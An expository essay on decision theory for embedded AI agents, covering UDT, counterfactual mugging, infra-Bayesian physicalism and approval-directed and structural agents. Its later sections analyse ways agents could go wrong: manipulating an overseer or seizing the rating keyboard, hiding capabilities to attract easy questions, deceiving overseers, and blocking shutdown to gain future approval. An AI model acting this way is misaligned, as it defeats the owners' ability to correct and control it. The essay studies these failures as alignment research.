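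Demski prefers an idea he attributes to Armstrong, in which the AI ignores its influence on the person's values when it makes plans. If Sally, whom the AI serves, and Ben, who is just as easy to persuade, both hear everything the AI says, the AI expects Ben to change his mind and Sally not to. It may then base its plans on a disagreement between them that will never happen.

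## Defining utility over programs

A goal may refer to something, such as ghosts, caloric or classical atoms, that the best model of the world turns out not to contain. A goal about programs is safer in this respect, because what a given program does when it runs is a mathematical fact that no discovery in physics can change.

### The world as a program that calls the agent

Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The AI has its own source code S and a bit string X containing all its memories and sensor data. It has to choose an output string Y. To choose well, it needs to know what would happen if S returned Y on input X instead of some other string Z.

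When an agent's program S outputs Y rather than Z on input X, some of the consequences are purely mathematical. Any program that calls S on X will receive Y, and may then run differently than it would have with Z. The choice also affects programs that don't contain S. If another routine always gives the same output as S, or always gives the first bit of S's output, then the choice of Y also fixes what that routine returns on X. An agent that cares how certain programs run can therefore influence them just by choosing its output.

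Dai extends this to physical things by treating the universe as a program that runs S somewhere inside it. The approach suits an embedded agent because it needs no boundary between agent and world. The agent is a piece of code within a larger program, which may call that code many times if the world contains copies or simulations of the agent.

Suppose that in the example of the diamond in the vault there are ten possible world programs with equal weight, and each begins by calling S for a plan. In five of them, no thief comes. In four, a thief takes the diamond unless the agent guards it, and in the last one a thief takes it whatever the agent does. The diamond survives in nine of the ten runs if S returns GUARD, and in five if S returns PHOTO. Assigning a utility of 1 to every execution history that ends with the diamond in the vault, and 0 to the rest, gives the same scores as before,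 0.9 for GUARD and 0.5 for PHOTO. But each history also records what the camera shows, and a designer who mistakenly defined utility over that part of the history would get an agent that chooses PHOTO.

In this example the odds are part of the agent's preferences. If what the agent wants from one program doesn't depend on what happens in the others, its preferences consist of a weight for each program and a utility for each way that program could run. Dai also allows preferences that don't split up like this, because the general utility function takes a whole vector $\langle E_1,E_2,\ldots\rangle$, where $E_i$ is the execution history of program $P_i$. For instance, an agent could want the diamond to survive in at least one program and not care in how many.

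Real world programs would be far too long to trace. Dai therefore gives the agent a "mathematical intuition", a subroutine that assigns probabilities to the vectors of execution histories for each output the agent might give. McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes this subroutine as a function $M(X,Y,E)$, the probability that the programs would run as in vector $E$ if the agent returned $Y$ on input $X$. The agent then returns

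$$Y^*=\arg\max_{Y}\sum_{E}M(X,Y,E)\,U(E)$$

The theory is called updateless decision theory (UDT) because the agent never uses X to update the weights of the programs.

The agent can still learn from experience. In one of Dai's examples, an urn holds five red and five white balls. A program draws them one by one, and before each draw it calls S to get the probability $p$ that the ball will be red. The answer scores $\log_2 p$ if the ball is red and $\log_2(1-p)$ if it is white, and the agent wants the best average score over all the orders in which the balls could come out. Its answer to the input "one red ball so far" affects the score only in orders that begin with red, and the second ball is also red in 4/9 of those. The best answer therefore maximizes $\tfrac49\log_2 p+\tfrac59\log_2(1-p)$, which gives $p=4/9$, the same probability a Bayesian would give after updating on the first ball.

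Dai goes further. Dai thinks a general decision theory should allow for preferences over all mathematical structures, because we can't rule out the physicist Max Tegmark's suggestion that every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically. An agent with such preferences would try to improve whichever parts of mathematics depend on its output.

### Counterfactual mugging

UDT differs from Bayesian updating when the agent's answer matters in a program that its input seems to rule out. The standard case is Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, a perfectly honest being that can predict your decisions, tosses a fair coin, which lands tails. It then asks you for \$100 and offers nothing in return. Omega explains that if the coin had landed heads, it would have given you \$10,000, but only if you were someone who would pay on tails.

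Dai writes this as a program that runs once for each side of the coin and calls the agent's code in both runs. In one run the agent decides whether to pay. In the other, Omega's prediction routine works out what the agent would have decided. With a weight of 0.5 on each run, the two policies score

$$\text{pay: } 0.5\cdot(-100)+0.5\cdot 10{,}000=4{,}950\qquad\text{refuse: } 0.5\cdot 0+0.5\cdot 0=0$$

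so the agent pays. An agent that updated on seeing tails would drop the other run and compare −100 with 0.

Paying can be better even if Omega's predictions are imperfect. Let $a$ be the probability that Omega predicts payment if the agent pays, and $b$ the probability that it predicts payment if the agent refuses. Paying is then better by $5{,}000(a-b)-50$, which is positive whenever $a$ exceeds $b$ by more than 0.01. The agent has to use its mathematical intuition to estimate $a$ and $b$, by examining Omega's routine and judging how closely it follows the agent's own code.

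*Updateless Decision Theory*, an article on the LessWrong wiki, presents this as a cure for dynamic inconsistency, where an agent wants one thing in advance and another when the time comes. The two most common decision theories are causal decision theory, which judges an act by its effects, and evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what the agent should expect on learning that it chose that act. Agents of both kinds normally refuse to pay Omega after the toss, although they would have agreed to if asked early enough. They therefore have a motive to rewrite their own code beforehand, which the article notes is risky. A UDT agent behaves as if it had already made every commitment it would have wanted to make.

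This also makes a UDT agent willing to carry out threats even when doing so leaves it worse off. In the article's example, Alice says she will hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her, but he steals a little anyway. Going after him now would only leave her worse off. Under UDT, she does it if people in Bob's position seldom steal from someone who follows through. An owner who wanted protection from theft might approve of that policy when she set it up but be appalled the one time her agent acted on it.

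A symmetric version of the puzzle weakens the obvious objection to paying Omega, which is that the \$10,000 belongs to a world the agent knows isn't real. In this version, whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for \$100 and then hands over \$10,000 if the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that takes the outcome that didn't happen into account gains \$9,900 every time, and one that ignores it gets nothing. In the original puzzle, though, an agent that pays on tails does end up \$100 poorer, so the defence of paying has to rest on the weights given to the two outcomes.

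*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* concerns where the two 0.5s come from. For Dai, they express how much the agent cares about each run, so its designers have to fix them in advance. They can't be the agent's current probabilities, because it has already seen the coin. Suppose Omega had used the parity of the millionth digit of π instead of a coin. The parity could not have been different, so there is only one run to care about. Whether the agent should pay then depends on whether its mathematical intuition still assigns some probability to the wrong parity after it has worked out the right one. Dai's theory doesn't specify whether it does.

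### Choosing a whole mapping at once

Dai later found a flaw in this first version, now called UDT1. UDT1 picks the best output for the input it has received without also choosing its outputs for other inputs. In the wiki article's example, someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers a choice of \$10 or \$20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two choices differ.

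The agent should say \$20 both times. But suppose its mathematical intuition assigns 90% probability to it saying \$10 on the other side, whatever it says on this one. Then saying \$10 has an expected value of 0.9 · \$10 = \$9 and saying \$20 has an expected value of 0.1 · \$20 = \$2, so it says \$10. It reasons the same way on the other side and says \$10 there too, which makes its pessimistic belief true.

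UDT1.1 fixes this by choosing a complete mapping $f$ from inputs to outputs. The mathematical intuition now gives the probability $M(f,E)$ of the execution histories $E$ if the agent implements $f$, and the agent finds

$$f^*=\arg\max_{f}\sum_{E}M(f,E)\,U(E)$$

before it looks at its input. It then returns $f^*(X)$. Saying \$20 on both sides is worth 20, saying \$10 on both is worth 10, and either mixed mapping is worth 0.

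UDT1.1 also helps when copies of an agent need to act differently. Suppose two copies receive the inputs 1 and 2, each answers A or B, and each gets \$10 if their answers differ. UDT1 may rate A and B equally on both inputs. If it breaks ties alphabetically, both copies answer A and get nothing. UDT1.1 finds two best mappings, "A on 1, B on 2" and the reverse. Both copies run the same search and break the tie the same way, so they choose the same mapping and give different answers.

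The mapping $f$ is a policy. An agent using UDT1.1 values it only for the execution histories it leads to, though another agent could also value a policy for its own sake. A real agent could only approximate the search over mappings, because even with two possible outputs and a camera of ten black-or-white pixels, there are 1,024 possible inputs and $2^{1024}$ mappings.

### What updateless decision theory leaves undefined

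Almost all the difficulty is in choosing the mathematical intuition, $M$. McAllister's definition requires only that its probabilities be non-negative and add up to 1. When Dai published the fix, one reader replied that it wasn't needed, because a UDT1 agent with a suitable intuition would send its two copies different ways. Another objected that this was cheating, because one can make the agent do anything by adjusting the intuition. Both readers are right. In every such puzzle, some version of $M$ gives the correct answer, but so far people have found it by working out the correct answer first.

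The agent's source code fixes what it returns on input X, so it will give only one of the outputs it considers. For each of the others, $M$ must describe how the world would run if a false mathematical statement were true, namely that the code returns that output. The agent that took five dollars instead of ten made its mistake when evaluating an output it did not give. Logical induction gives an agent reasonable probabilities for mathematical claims it hasn't yet proved, which is part of what $M$ requires, but those probabilities aren't necessarily a good guide to outputs the agent will not give. Dai describes maximizing expected utility over this kind of uncertainty as a placeholder until someone finds the right method.

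A second open problem Dai names is how to translate what a person wants into a utility function on execution histories. The ten vault programs had a variable for the diamond only because they were invented to have one. A program that simulated quantum fields would have no such variable, so the pointers problem arises again.

It isn't always clear which program describes a situation. Two programs can both seem to describe it accurately but lead to different decisions, for example because one represents Omega's predictor as a call to the agent's code and the other represents it as a separate routine that happens to return the same output.

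### Working out which computations the universe runs

Dai's agent receives its list of world programs from its designers. A real agent has to learn what the world is like, without being given physics as code with the calls to S marked. In 2021 Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory in which the agent infers from its beliefs about the physical world which computations the universe runs, including its own.

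Part of the motivation for defining utility over programs was a flaw in agents like AIXI, which describe the world through their own inputs and prefer simple descriptions. "All the pixels go black" is a simple event for such an agent, so it takes seriously the hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever this happens, even if someone has just thrown a towel over the camera. An agent that described the world in terms of atoms or fields would find this hypothesis unlikely, because a black camera image is a very complicated event in those terms.

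The construction starts with a finite list of programs whose results might matter. An answer sheet $\gamma$ assigns a result to every program on the list, and $\Gamma$ is the set of all answer sheets. With two programs that each return 0 or 1, there are four sheets. Only one is mathematically correct, but an agent with limited computing power doesn't know which.

A hypothesis $\Theta$ then combines beliefs about the answer sheet with beliefs about the physical state, which comes from some set $\Phi$. One hypothesis can use atoms for $\Phi$ and another quantum fields. A hypothesis is informative because of how it links the two parts. If a calculator is working, for example, the physical state of its display depends on the correct answer to the sum someone typed in.

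The bridge transform adds a third item, a set $\alpha$ of answer sheets that the physical facts don't distinguish. The universe runs the computation 7 × 9 if every sheet in $\alpha$ gives 63 as the answer. If one sheet gives 63 and another gives 42, nothing physical depends on the answer, so nobody has worked it out, typed it into a calculator or laid out 63 objects in seven rows of nine.

To find out which sets $\alpha$ are possible, the transform changes the mathematics and checks whether the physics objects. Formally, a joint belief $\theta$ about $\gamma$, $\alpha$ and the physical state belongs to the transform of $\Theta$ if $\gamma$ always lies in $\alpha$ and, for every function $s$ from answer sheets to answer sheets,

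$$\mathrm{pr}\;\chi\;(s\times \mathrm{id})_*\,\theta\in\Theta$$

Reading from right to left, $(s\times \mathrm{id})_*$ replaces each sheet $\gamma$ with $s(\gamma)$ and leaves the rest alone, $\chi$ throws out the cases where the new sheet is no longer in $\alpha$, and $\mathrm{pr}$ forgets $\alpha$. What remains has to be a belief that the hypothesis already allowed. (Throwing out cases can leave a total probability below 1, so the theory counts such partial distributions as beliefs too.)

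Suppose a program returns 0 or 1, and a lamp is on with probability 0.8 if the program returns 0 and 0.3 if it returns 1. One way to produce these probabilities is to light the lamp with probability 0.6 half the time, regardless of the program, and have it show the program's result the other half, on for 0 and off for 1. The lamp is then on with probability 0.5 · 0.6 + 0.5 · 1 = 0.8 if the result is 0, and 0.5 · 0.6 = 0.3 if it is 1. Kosoy and Appel prove that the probability that the program isn't running is at most 1 minus the total variation distance between the two distributions. That distance is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 here, so the universe runs the program with probability at least 0.5.

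Finally, the agent has a loss function $L(\gamma,\alpha)$, which is a utility function with the sign reversed. It depends on the results of computations and on which of them the universe runs, but not on $\Phi$. For each policy, the agent keeps the possibilities in which its own program follows that policy and finds the highest expected loss among them. It picks the policy for which this loss is lowest. The agent takes responsibility only for its behaviour on histories that the universe runs. Kosoy and Appel added this restriction because a UDT agent also takes responsibility for copies with false memories, and an agent that can't trust its memory can't be shown to learn. They call their definition of this step tentative.

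### Why ordinary probabilities are not enough

In the lamp example, the hypothesis doesn't specify how likely the program is to return 0. It contains every distribution over the two results. This openness, known as Knightian uncertainty, is essential. Suppose the agent instead gave each result a probability of exactly 1/2, and nothing physical depended on the program. The bridge transform should then show that the program isn't running. It checks this by replacing every 1 with a 0, which makes 0 the certain result. The hypothesis allows only a probability of 1/2, so the check fails. It fails even if the program is assumed to have only a small chance of being idle, so the transform's result is that the program is certainly running. With a single probability distribution, the result is roughly the same for every program, so a loss that depends on which programs run can't distinguish between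 outcomes.

The agent's beliefs must also leave its own choices open. If it assigned a definite probability distribution to its own behaviour, most of the policies it wanted to compare would contradict its beliefs. An embedded agent is also too small to hold a complete description of the world, but a set of distributions can describe some features and leave the rest open.

### A diamond goal without rebinding

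Infra-Bayesian physicalism deals with ontological crises by defining the agent's loss over computations, whichever physical theory the agent adopts. Hypotheses about atoms and hypotheses about fields use different physical states, but the bridge transform turns each into beliefs about the same list of computations. A reader asked Kosoy how the physical states helped to solve the problem if the theory then discards them. Kosoy answered that they don't, and that the solution is to assert that facts about computations are the right ontology and translate everything else into it.

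To make a diamond maximizer, the designers choose a theory of physics in which "diamond" has a clear definition, such as classical chemistry, and write a program that simulates it. A history containing diamonds counts as real if the universe runs the computations that simulate that history. If the agent later replaces its atomic model of physics with one based on quantum fields, it can check whether a world made of fields still carries out the chemical computation, without having to identify diamonds in the new model.

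This removes the rebinding step, but the designers have to be right about the simulation. A definition of diamond based on chemistry may agree with one based on quantum mechanics in our universe but differ from it in another. Classical chemistry is also only approximately true of a real stone, so the designers need to know how close an approximation has to be for the universe to count as running the simulation. Kosoy and Appel leave open what to do when the chosen physics involves chance. For human values, they imagine a loss function stated in a "theory of people" that our brains already contain but nobody has written down.

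### Why more computation is never worse

The original bridge transform can establish that a program is running but never that it isn't, because a closer look at the physical world might always reveal some small process that depends on the program's result. This limitation is awkward for an agent that plans for the worst case.

Suppose the designers assign a loss of 10 if a certain painful experience occurs anywhere and 0 if it doesn't. The agent can never rule out that the universe runs the painful computation, so the worst-case loss is 10 even when nothing suggests that the computation is running. Preventing the experience doesn't lower that loss. Kosoy and Appel prove that, in general, the agent behaves as if its loss function obeyed the monotonicity principle, under which running more computations is never worse.

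Kosoy illustrates the principle with a selfish agent that can have two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. Its losses have to satisfy

$$L(\text{neither})\ge L(\text{red})\ge L(\text{both})$$

and the same with green in place of red. Death is the worst thing that can happen to this agent, and an extra copy of it can never do harm. For an unselfish agent, the destruction of the universe is the worst outcome, and adding a separate world can't make things worse, whatever goes on in it.

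Most people disagree, and can easily imagine lives worse than no life at all and worlds it would be better not to create. Kosoy and Appel offered four replies, roughly in order of plausibility. First, a perfect physicalist may have to obey the principle, but people aren't perfect physicalists, since evolution never required them to be. Second, the mathematics may contain a mistake. Third, no agent can be sure that death is the end, so a preference for death over suffering might express a belief about what comes after. Fourth, perhaps we should accept the principle, even though it is odd. About a year later, Kosoy still thought that every known solution meant "biting a strange philosophical bullet".

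Kosoy and Appel's practical defence is that an AI with a monotonic version of its user's values would usually do nearly what the user wants. It would go wrong if it had to choose between destroying everything and something even worse, but that choice would arise only after a great deal had already gone wrong. It might also create several separate worlds, some of them bad, but it would seldom have a reason to. One exception they give is an AI that serves both Alice and Bob. It might give each of them a separate world, and Alice's world might contain a Bob who suffers terribly. This exception is serious because many designers would ask for a compromise between several people.

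In 2025 Ogren presented a version without the principle, based on mathematics by Kosoy. The new "conservative" transform takes the possibilities that the original allows and keeps only those in which the universe runs as little as the hypothesis permits. A hypothesis can now specify that a program isn't running, so the loss function can take any form, including one that assigns a lower loss to an empty universe than to a painful one.

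A drawback of the conservative transform is that narrowing a hypothesis can introduce new possibilities, which never happens with the original transform. Suppose an agent knows nothing about a program's result, and no physical fact bears on it. The conservative transform then implies that the program isn't running. If the agent narrows its hypothesis to "the result is 0", the transform implies that the program is running, a possibility that the broader hypothesis had excluded. This makes some sense, because an agent that knows the result is itself a part of the world that depends on it. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar workaround in 2021 and expected it to damage the agent's ability to learn. Nobody has yet proved how well an agent of either kind learns, and Ogren calls this the biggest gap in the theory.

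### Choosing between written programs

Economists use programs differently. In *Constructive Decision Theory*, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2009) object that real decisions don't come with a list of states and outcomes. People choose between options like "buy 100 shares of IBM" and "if the broker recommends IBM, buy IBM, otherwise buy Google". The theory treats these descriptions as the objects of choice. It represents them as syntactic programs, which are strings of symbols with no meaning assigned yet, and derives states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities from the agent's preferences between them.

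The language has a finite set of tests, which are yes-or-no questions about the world, and a finite set of basic choices. If $t$ is a test and $a$ and $b$ are choices, then "if $t$ then $a$ else $b$" is also a choice. An atom is a complete set of answers to the basic tests, so $n$ tests give $2^n$ atoms. Each program gives one basic choice at every atom.

The main axiom, cancellation, concerns two lists of programs that balance, in the sense that at every atom both lists pick out the same basic choices the same number of times. If every program in the first list except the last is at least as good as its partner in the second, then the last program in the second list must be at least as good as its partner in the first. For example, let $t$ be "the alarm is ringing", $a$ "guard the diamond" and $b$ "patrol the building". These two lists balance:

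| | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | if $t$ then $a$ else $b$ | $a$ |
| Second pair | if $t$ then $b$ else $a$ | $b$ |

An agent that likes "if $t$ then $a$ else $b$" at least as much as always guarding must like always patrolling at least as much as "if $t$ then $b$ else $a$". Whether $t$ is true or false, one of the two conditional programs guards and the other patrols, and the same holds for the two unconditional programs. So if one conditional program is at least as good as the unconditional program it is compared with, the other can be no better than the remaining one.

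Cancellation implies that preferences are transitive and that the agent can ignore the parts that two programs share, but it is stronger than those two conditions combined. Blume and colleagues prove that a complete ranking of programs satisfies cancellation exactly when it matches expected utility for some set of states, set of outcomes, probability distribution and utility function. If the agent can't compare some programs, a stronger form of the axiom gives a set of probabilities and utilities, and the agent prefers one program to another when it has higher expected utility under all of them. If the language also includes lotteries between programs, the theorem needs a continuity axiom as well.

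The result does not fully determine what the agent believes or wants. Suppose an agent ranks $a$ first, then "if $t$ then $a$ else $b$", then "if $t$ then $b$ else $a$", then $b$. This ranking fits any probability for $t$ above one half, such as 0.51 or 0.99, with any utilities that put the result of $a$ above the result of $b$. The outcomes are also constructed, and Blume and colleagues concede that talk of beliefs and desires makes sense here only if something outside the theory justifies the chosen outcomes. A designer who wants the diamond to stay in the vault can't learn from the theorem whether an agent's outcomes are diamonds or camera images.

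*Language-based Decisions* (Bjorndahl and Halpern, 2021) extends the approach to the effects of actions. Its basic choices have the form $do(\varphi)$, meaning that the agent makes the statement $\varphi$ true, for example by raising the minimum wage to \$15. This description leaves out what happens to jobs and prices, so each agent assumes that the result will be whichever state with a \$15 minimum wage it considers closest to the present one. Two agents may disagree about which state that is. The theory recovers this notion of closeness from the agent's preferences. Dai's mathematical intuition similarly has to fill in the rest of the world around a single stipulated fact. But preferences reveal only how an agent fills in the gaps, and an agent with absurd ideas about the effects of its actions could still satisfy the axioms.

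### When the agent does not see that two programs are equivalent

An agent that satisfies cancellation must be indifferent between programs that it recognizes as equivalent. Which programs it recognizes as equivalent depends on its theory, the set of statements it takes to be true of the world. In an experiment by McNeil and colleagues (1982), people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. One group learned how many patients out of 100 would survive, and the other learned how many would die. The figures were equivalent. For example, the first group was told that 34 patients would be alive five years after surgery, and the second that 66 would be dead. Radiation was preferred by 18% of those given survival figures and 44% of those given death figures.

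Blume and colleagues can represent such a person as an expected-utility maximizer. The person's theory doesn't include the rule that "34 of 100 are alive" and "66 of 100 are dead" describe the same event, so in some states one statement is true and the other isn't. A choice that depends on the first statement therefore differs from one that depends on the second, and the person may value them differently without breaking any axiom.

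The same approach covers failures of purely logical reasoning. One program might pay out if "$t_1$ and $t_2$, or else $t_3$" holds, and another if it is false that "$t_1$ and $t_3$ both fail, or $t_2$ and $t_3$ both fail". These conditions are logically equivalent, but not obviously so. To model an agent that misses the equivalence, Blume and colleagues add states in which one formula is true and the other false, and even states in which a statement and its negation are both true. They keep the construction finite by restricting the agent to a fixed list of formulas. The representation theorems still hold.

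This makes the preference easier for a limited agent to have, since it no longer needs to know every logical truth. But satisfying the axioms doesn't protect the agent's owner from worthless exchanges. If the agent values one program at 0.6 and an equivalent one at 0.5, it will give up almost 0.1 to exchange the second for the first, even though the exchange changes nothing in the world.

A missed equivalence can cost a UDT agent much more. Suppose Omega's predictor is a rewritten copy of the agent's code, with different variable names and a faster search. If the agent doesn't recognize that the predictor is equivalent to itself, its mathematical intuition will treat the prediction as independent of its choice, so $a-b=0$. It will then refuse to pay the \$100 and lose \$4,950 on average by its own utility function. No program can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent,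 so an agent that cares about how programs run will always be exposed to some mistakes of this kind.

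## Defining utility over outputs and policies

An agent that values the runs of programs has to work out how those runs depend on its output. A designer can remove this need by defining utility over the output itself, as with twitch bot. The agent then looks up the utility of each possible output and picks the output with the highest utility, so it needs no model of the world.

In the vault example, the designer could give GUARD a utility of 1 and PHOTO a utility of 0. The agent would then guard the diamond even if it knew nothing about diamonds, cameras or thieves, so the preference passes the first test as easily as any preference can. But the designer had to know that PHOTO means putting a picture in front of the lens and neglecting the diamond. If the plan had been described to her as "adjust the camera for a clearer image", she might have given it a utility of 1.

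Real outputs don't come with descriptions. A robot's output is a series of motor commands, and with eight possible commands at each of ten steps, there are more than a billion possible series. Some of them end with a photograph in front of the lens, and whoever assigns the scores has to know which. This moves the work of predicting what each series will do from the agent to the scorer.

### Approval-directed agents

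Paul Christiano worked this idea out in a 2014 essay, *Approval directed agents*. An agent called Arthur estimates how a human overseer, Hugh, would rate each available action if he considered it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating:

$$a^*=\arg\max_a \mathbb{E}[\,r(a)\,]$$

where $r(a)$ is Hugh's rating. Hugh doesn't actually have to rate anything, since Arthur works from a prediction of what he would say. Arthur therefore needs a model of Hugh, which makes his job harder than twitch bot's, but the judgment about what an action will lead to is Hugh's.

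Arthur acts only on what looks good to both him and Hugh, so the weaker of the two limits the quality of his decisions. At chess he would play the moves Hugh thinks are good and pass over a winning move Hugh could not understand. Christiano thinks this limit is less severe than it seems. The imagined Hugh can take far longer over a decision than the real Hugh, and can use powerful computers, assistants and hindsight. He can also judge much smaller steps, such as which line of play a chess program should explore next. If the imagined Hugh thought carefully about each of the billions of small decisions a program makes every second, the whole system could be much smarter than Hugh. Arthur can also help design a better overseer for his successor.

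The main attraction is that the designers' mistakes should be easier to notice. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error from the people who would correct it. But if Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur just behaves carelessly too, and Christiano expects people to notice. He makes an exception for cases where Hugh deliberately approves actions that conceal the mistake. The vault example suggests a wider exception, because an overseer who approves PHOTO without understanding it conceals the mistake by accident.

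Hugh also has to choose his ratings carefully. Suppose Arthur can drive across a bridge or take a detour. He thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the better action 1 and the other 0, driving has an expected rating of 0.99 and the detour 0.01, so Arthur drives. Hugh could instead rate a safe crossing 1, the detour 0.995 and a collapse 0. Driving still has an expected rating of 0.99, but Arthur now takes the detour because its rating is higher. Hugh could also approve of driving only if Arthur knows that the bridge is safe. Christiano recommends using both approaches.

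### Objections to relying on approval

Arthur might win approval by manipulating Hugh. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* describes an agent that persuades its overseer that it is conscious and deserves reward. A reader asked why an agent that picks one action at a time would have an incentive to do this. The answer depends on how big an action is. If a single action can be a long speech, the speech may persuade Hugh while he is rating it. If an action is a single word, it can't persuade him much, but Hugh has to think many words ahead to judge whether it is a good one.

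Another difficulty arises if Arthur learns about approval from numbers that Hugh types in, sometimes after the fact. A clever Arthur will realize that an action's rating is whatever someone eventually enters. According to Christiano, Arthur still won't try to manipulate the ratings, because he only predicts the rating of his current action. But if he expects that after seizing the keyboard he would enter a 1 for having seized it, then seizing it has the highest expected rating, so he does it. If he expected Hugh to stay in control and enter a 0, he would leave the keyboard alone. Either expectation is consistent with the behaviour it produces. Keeping actions small helps here too, because no single action can then contain a whole plan for taking control.

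Arthur may also need goals of his own to predict Hugh well. He might run a calculation because it will improve his prediction, which is ordinary goal-directed behaviour inside an approval-directed agent. Christiano replies that Hugh's approval can govern the internal steps too, so that Arthur runs the calculation because Hugh would approve of running it. One critic answered that this only moves Hugh's errors to a lower level. Approval also can't govern every step, since a program can't consult Hugh before each instruction when consulting him requires running instructions. Christiano points out that goal-directed programs have the same limit, because at the lowest level they also run whatever instruction comes next in the code.

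The hardest problem may be actions that work for reasons Hugh can't see. If he approves only actions he understands, Arthur will be less useful than an agent that pursues results. Hugh could instead approve whatever has worked before, but then he relies on his record of what worked. In the vault, that record may be the camera footage. Every past use of PHOTO was followed by a picture of a diamond, so the footage could lead him to approve PHOTO.

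Christiano at first doubted that a search over black-box programs, judged only by their behaviour, would produce approval-directed agents. A program that earned high approval in tests might not act to earn it elsewhere. He later came to think that such agents could probably come from black-box search or from gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks.

### Narrow and broad preferences

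Christiano groups approval-directed agents with two similar designs under the name "act-based agents". An imitation learner does what its user would tell it to do, and a narrow value learner does what its user would prefer it to do. All three serve the user's short-term preferences, though these may be the preferences she would have after long thought. A chess player may prefer to castle now, to keep her bishop, to win the game, to gain respect for her research team, or to live a fulfilling life. Castling is the narrowest of these preferences, and act-based agents serve preferences near that end of the range.

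Christiano expects narrow preferences to tolerate errors. An agent needs only a vague understanding of people to know that its user would not approve of being killed. With a slightly wrong idea of what she wants, it would often still ask her questions and avoid manipulating her, and her answers would then correct that idea.

Yudkowsky was less optimistic, arguing that a system that learns to predict approval might conclude that people approve of whatever maximizes expected utility, using a utility function slightly different from theirs, and then do something irreversible because it scored highest. Christiano replied that any person would see this as a comically bad prediction of what people approve of, though he allowed that this may seem obvious only because people are good at predicting each other. Another commenter argued, seemingly correctly, that an approximate model of approval is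 probably good enough if the agent picks from actions people ordinarily take. If it instead searches a huge set of actions for the highest predicted approval, it will tend to find the ones where the prediction is most wrong.

### Utility over a whole decision rule

*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* objects to act-based agents on different grounds. It treats them as still reasoning about consequences, only over shorter periods, and argues that they would take over the world if they could do it quickly enough. It proposes structural agents instead, where the utility function ranks the agent's own decision rules.

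In the essay's loop between agent and environment, *decide* is the step that turns internal states into actions. Let $C$ be a world model that specifies everything except *decide*. A structural agent fills in each possible rule and picks the best result:

$$\mathit{decide}^*=\arg\max_{\mathit{decide}\,\in A^I}U(C+\mathit{decide})$$

Here $A^I$ is the set of all rules that assign an action in $A$ to each internal state in $I$. When the agent is in internal state $i$, it outputs $\mathit{decide}^*(i)$.

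Suppose the vault agent has two internal states, "quiet" and "alarm", and can either patrol or guard. It has four possible rules, and the owner could give a utility of 1 to "patrol when quiet, guard when there is an alarm" and 0 to the other three. The agent then has a preference about alarms even if there is never an alarm. (UDT1.1 also chooses a whole rule, but it values the rule only for the program runs that follow.)

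A more ambitious structural agent tries to match a target. The essay's target is HCH, an imaginary setup in which a person answers questions with the help of assistants, each of whom is a person with assistants of the same kind, and so on without end. If $P$ is a probability distribution over inputs and $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the agent's utility is

$$U(\mathit{decide})=-\,\mathbb{E}_{i\sim P}\big[D(\mathrm{HCH}(i)\,\|\,\mathit{decide}(i))\big]$$

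The essay prints this without the minus sign, which would make the agent seek the worst match. A reader asked why an agent that could calculate the mismatch wouldn't just output HCH's answer. The example is meant for an agent with limited resources (here, one megabyte of memory) that has to decide how to use them.

But an agent that can only approximate its target may choose a dangerous approximation. Suppose the target always guards the diamond. A rule that guards 98% of the time and otherwise does nothing has a mismatch of $-\ln 0.98\approx 0.020$. A rule that guards 99% of the time and otherwise hands the diamond to a thief has a mismatch of $-\ln 0.99\approx 0.010$, so the agent prefers it. The mismatch depends on how often the agent departs from the target, regardless of how much harm each departure does. The essay acknowledges that slightly imperfect agents could be catastrophic and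 leaves the problem open.

### Attracting easy inputs

The distribution $P$ causes a further problem because the inputs people send depend on how the agent answers. For example, people choose what to type into a search engine partly based on what they think it can find. An agent that maximizes its average match can therefore gain by answering in ways that lead people to send it easy questions.

This example uses invented numbers to compare two rules, "Able" and "Dull". Able handles hard questions fairly well, so half of the questions people ask it are hard. Dull handles hard questions so badly that people nearly stop asking them.

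| Rule | Mismatch on easy questions | Mismatch on hard questions | Share of hard questions | Average mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able | 0 | 0.4 | 50% | 0.2 |
| Dull | 0 | 2 | 5% | 0.1 |

If both rules received the same questions, half of them hard, Dull would have an average mismatch of 1 and the agent would choose Able. But people adapt their questions to the rule, so the agent does better with Dull and has a reason to hide what it can do.

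An agent that considers only the effects of its present answer doesn't have this incentive, because the question has already arrived and the answer can't change it. The incentive appears when an agent thinks of itself as choosing the rule that all its copies follow, including those whose answers shaped what people now ask. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* treats the loss of ability as a smaller concern than this reasoning, which might also lead an agent to deceive its overseers.

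One way out is to judge a rule by its worst mismatch on any input, which makes the distribution irrelevant. But then a single absurd input that nobody would ever send could decide which rule is best. Another is to make the utility function conditional, so that the agent takes its internal state as given and that state determines a utility function over what it does next. Mathematically, though, a function that takes an internal state and returns a utility function over actions is the same thing as a utility function over pairs of states and actions, so the change in form doesn't change the incentive. The essay therefore suggests requiring the agent to be certain that its input could not have been different, though it describes the matter as still confusing. An agent with that certainty would refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, because it would give no weight to the possibility that the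 coin had landed the other way.

### Short horizons and the missing boundary

Agents that value their own outputs can still resist shutdown if they care about future outputs. Suppose the owner wants to switch the agent off. Allowing this earns an approval of 1 now and nothing afterwards. Blocking her earns 0 now and, because the agent will go back to useful work, 0.9 at each of the next nine steps. An agent that maximizes total approval blocks her, because 8.1 is more than 1, while one that counts only the current step lets her switch it off, because it gets 1 instead of 0.

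Choosing a whole policy doesn't help if the policy is scored by total approval over time. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* concludes that safe agents of this kind might have to be myopic, never giving up reward now for reward later, but nobody understands myopia well enough to know whether it would suffice. Myopia also limits what the agent can do for its owner, since any plan with delayed benefits has to come from the person scoring each step.

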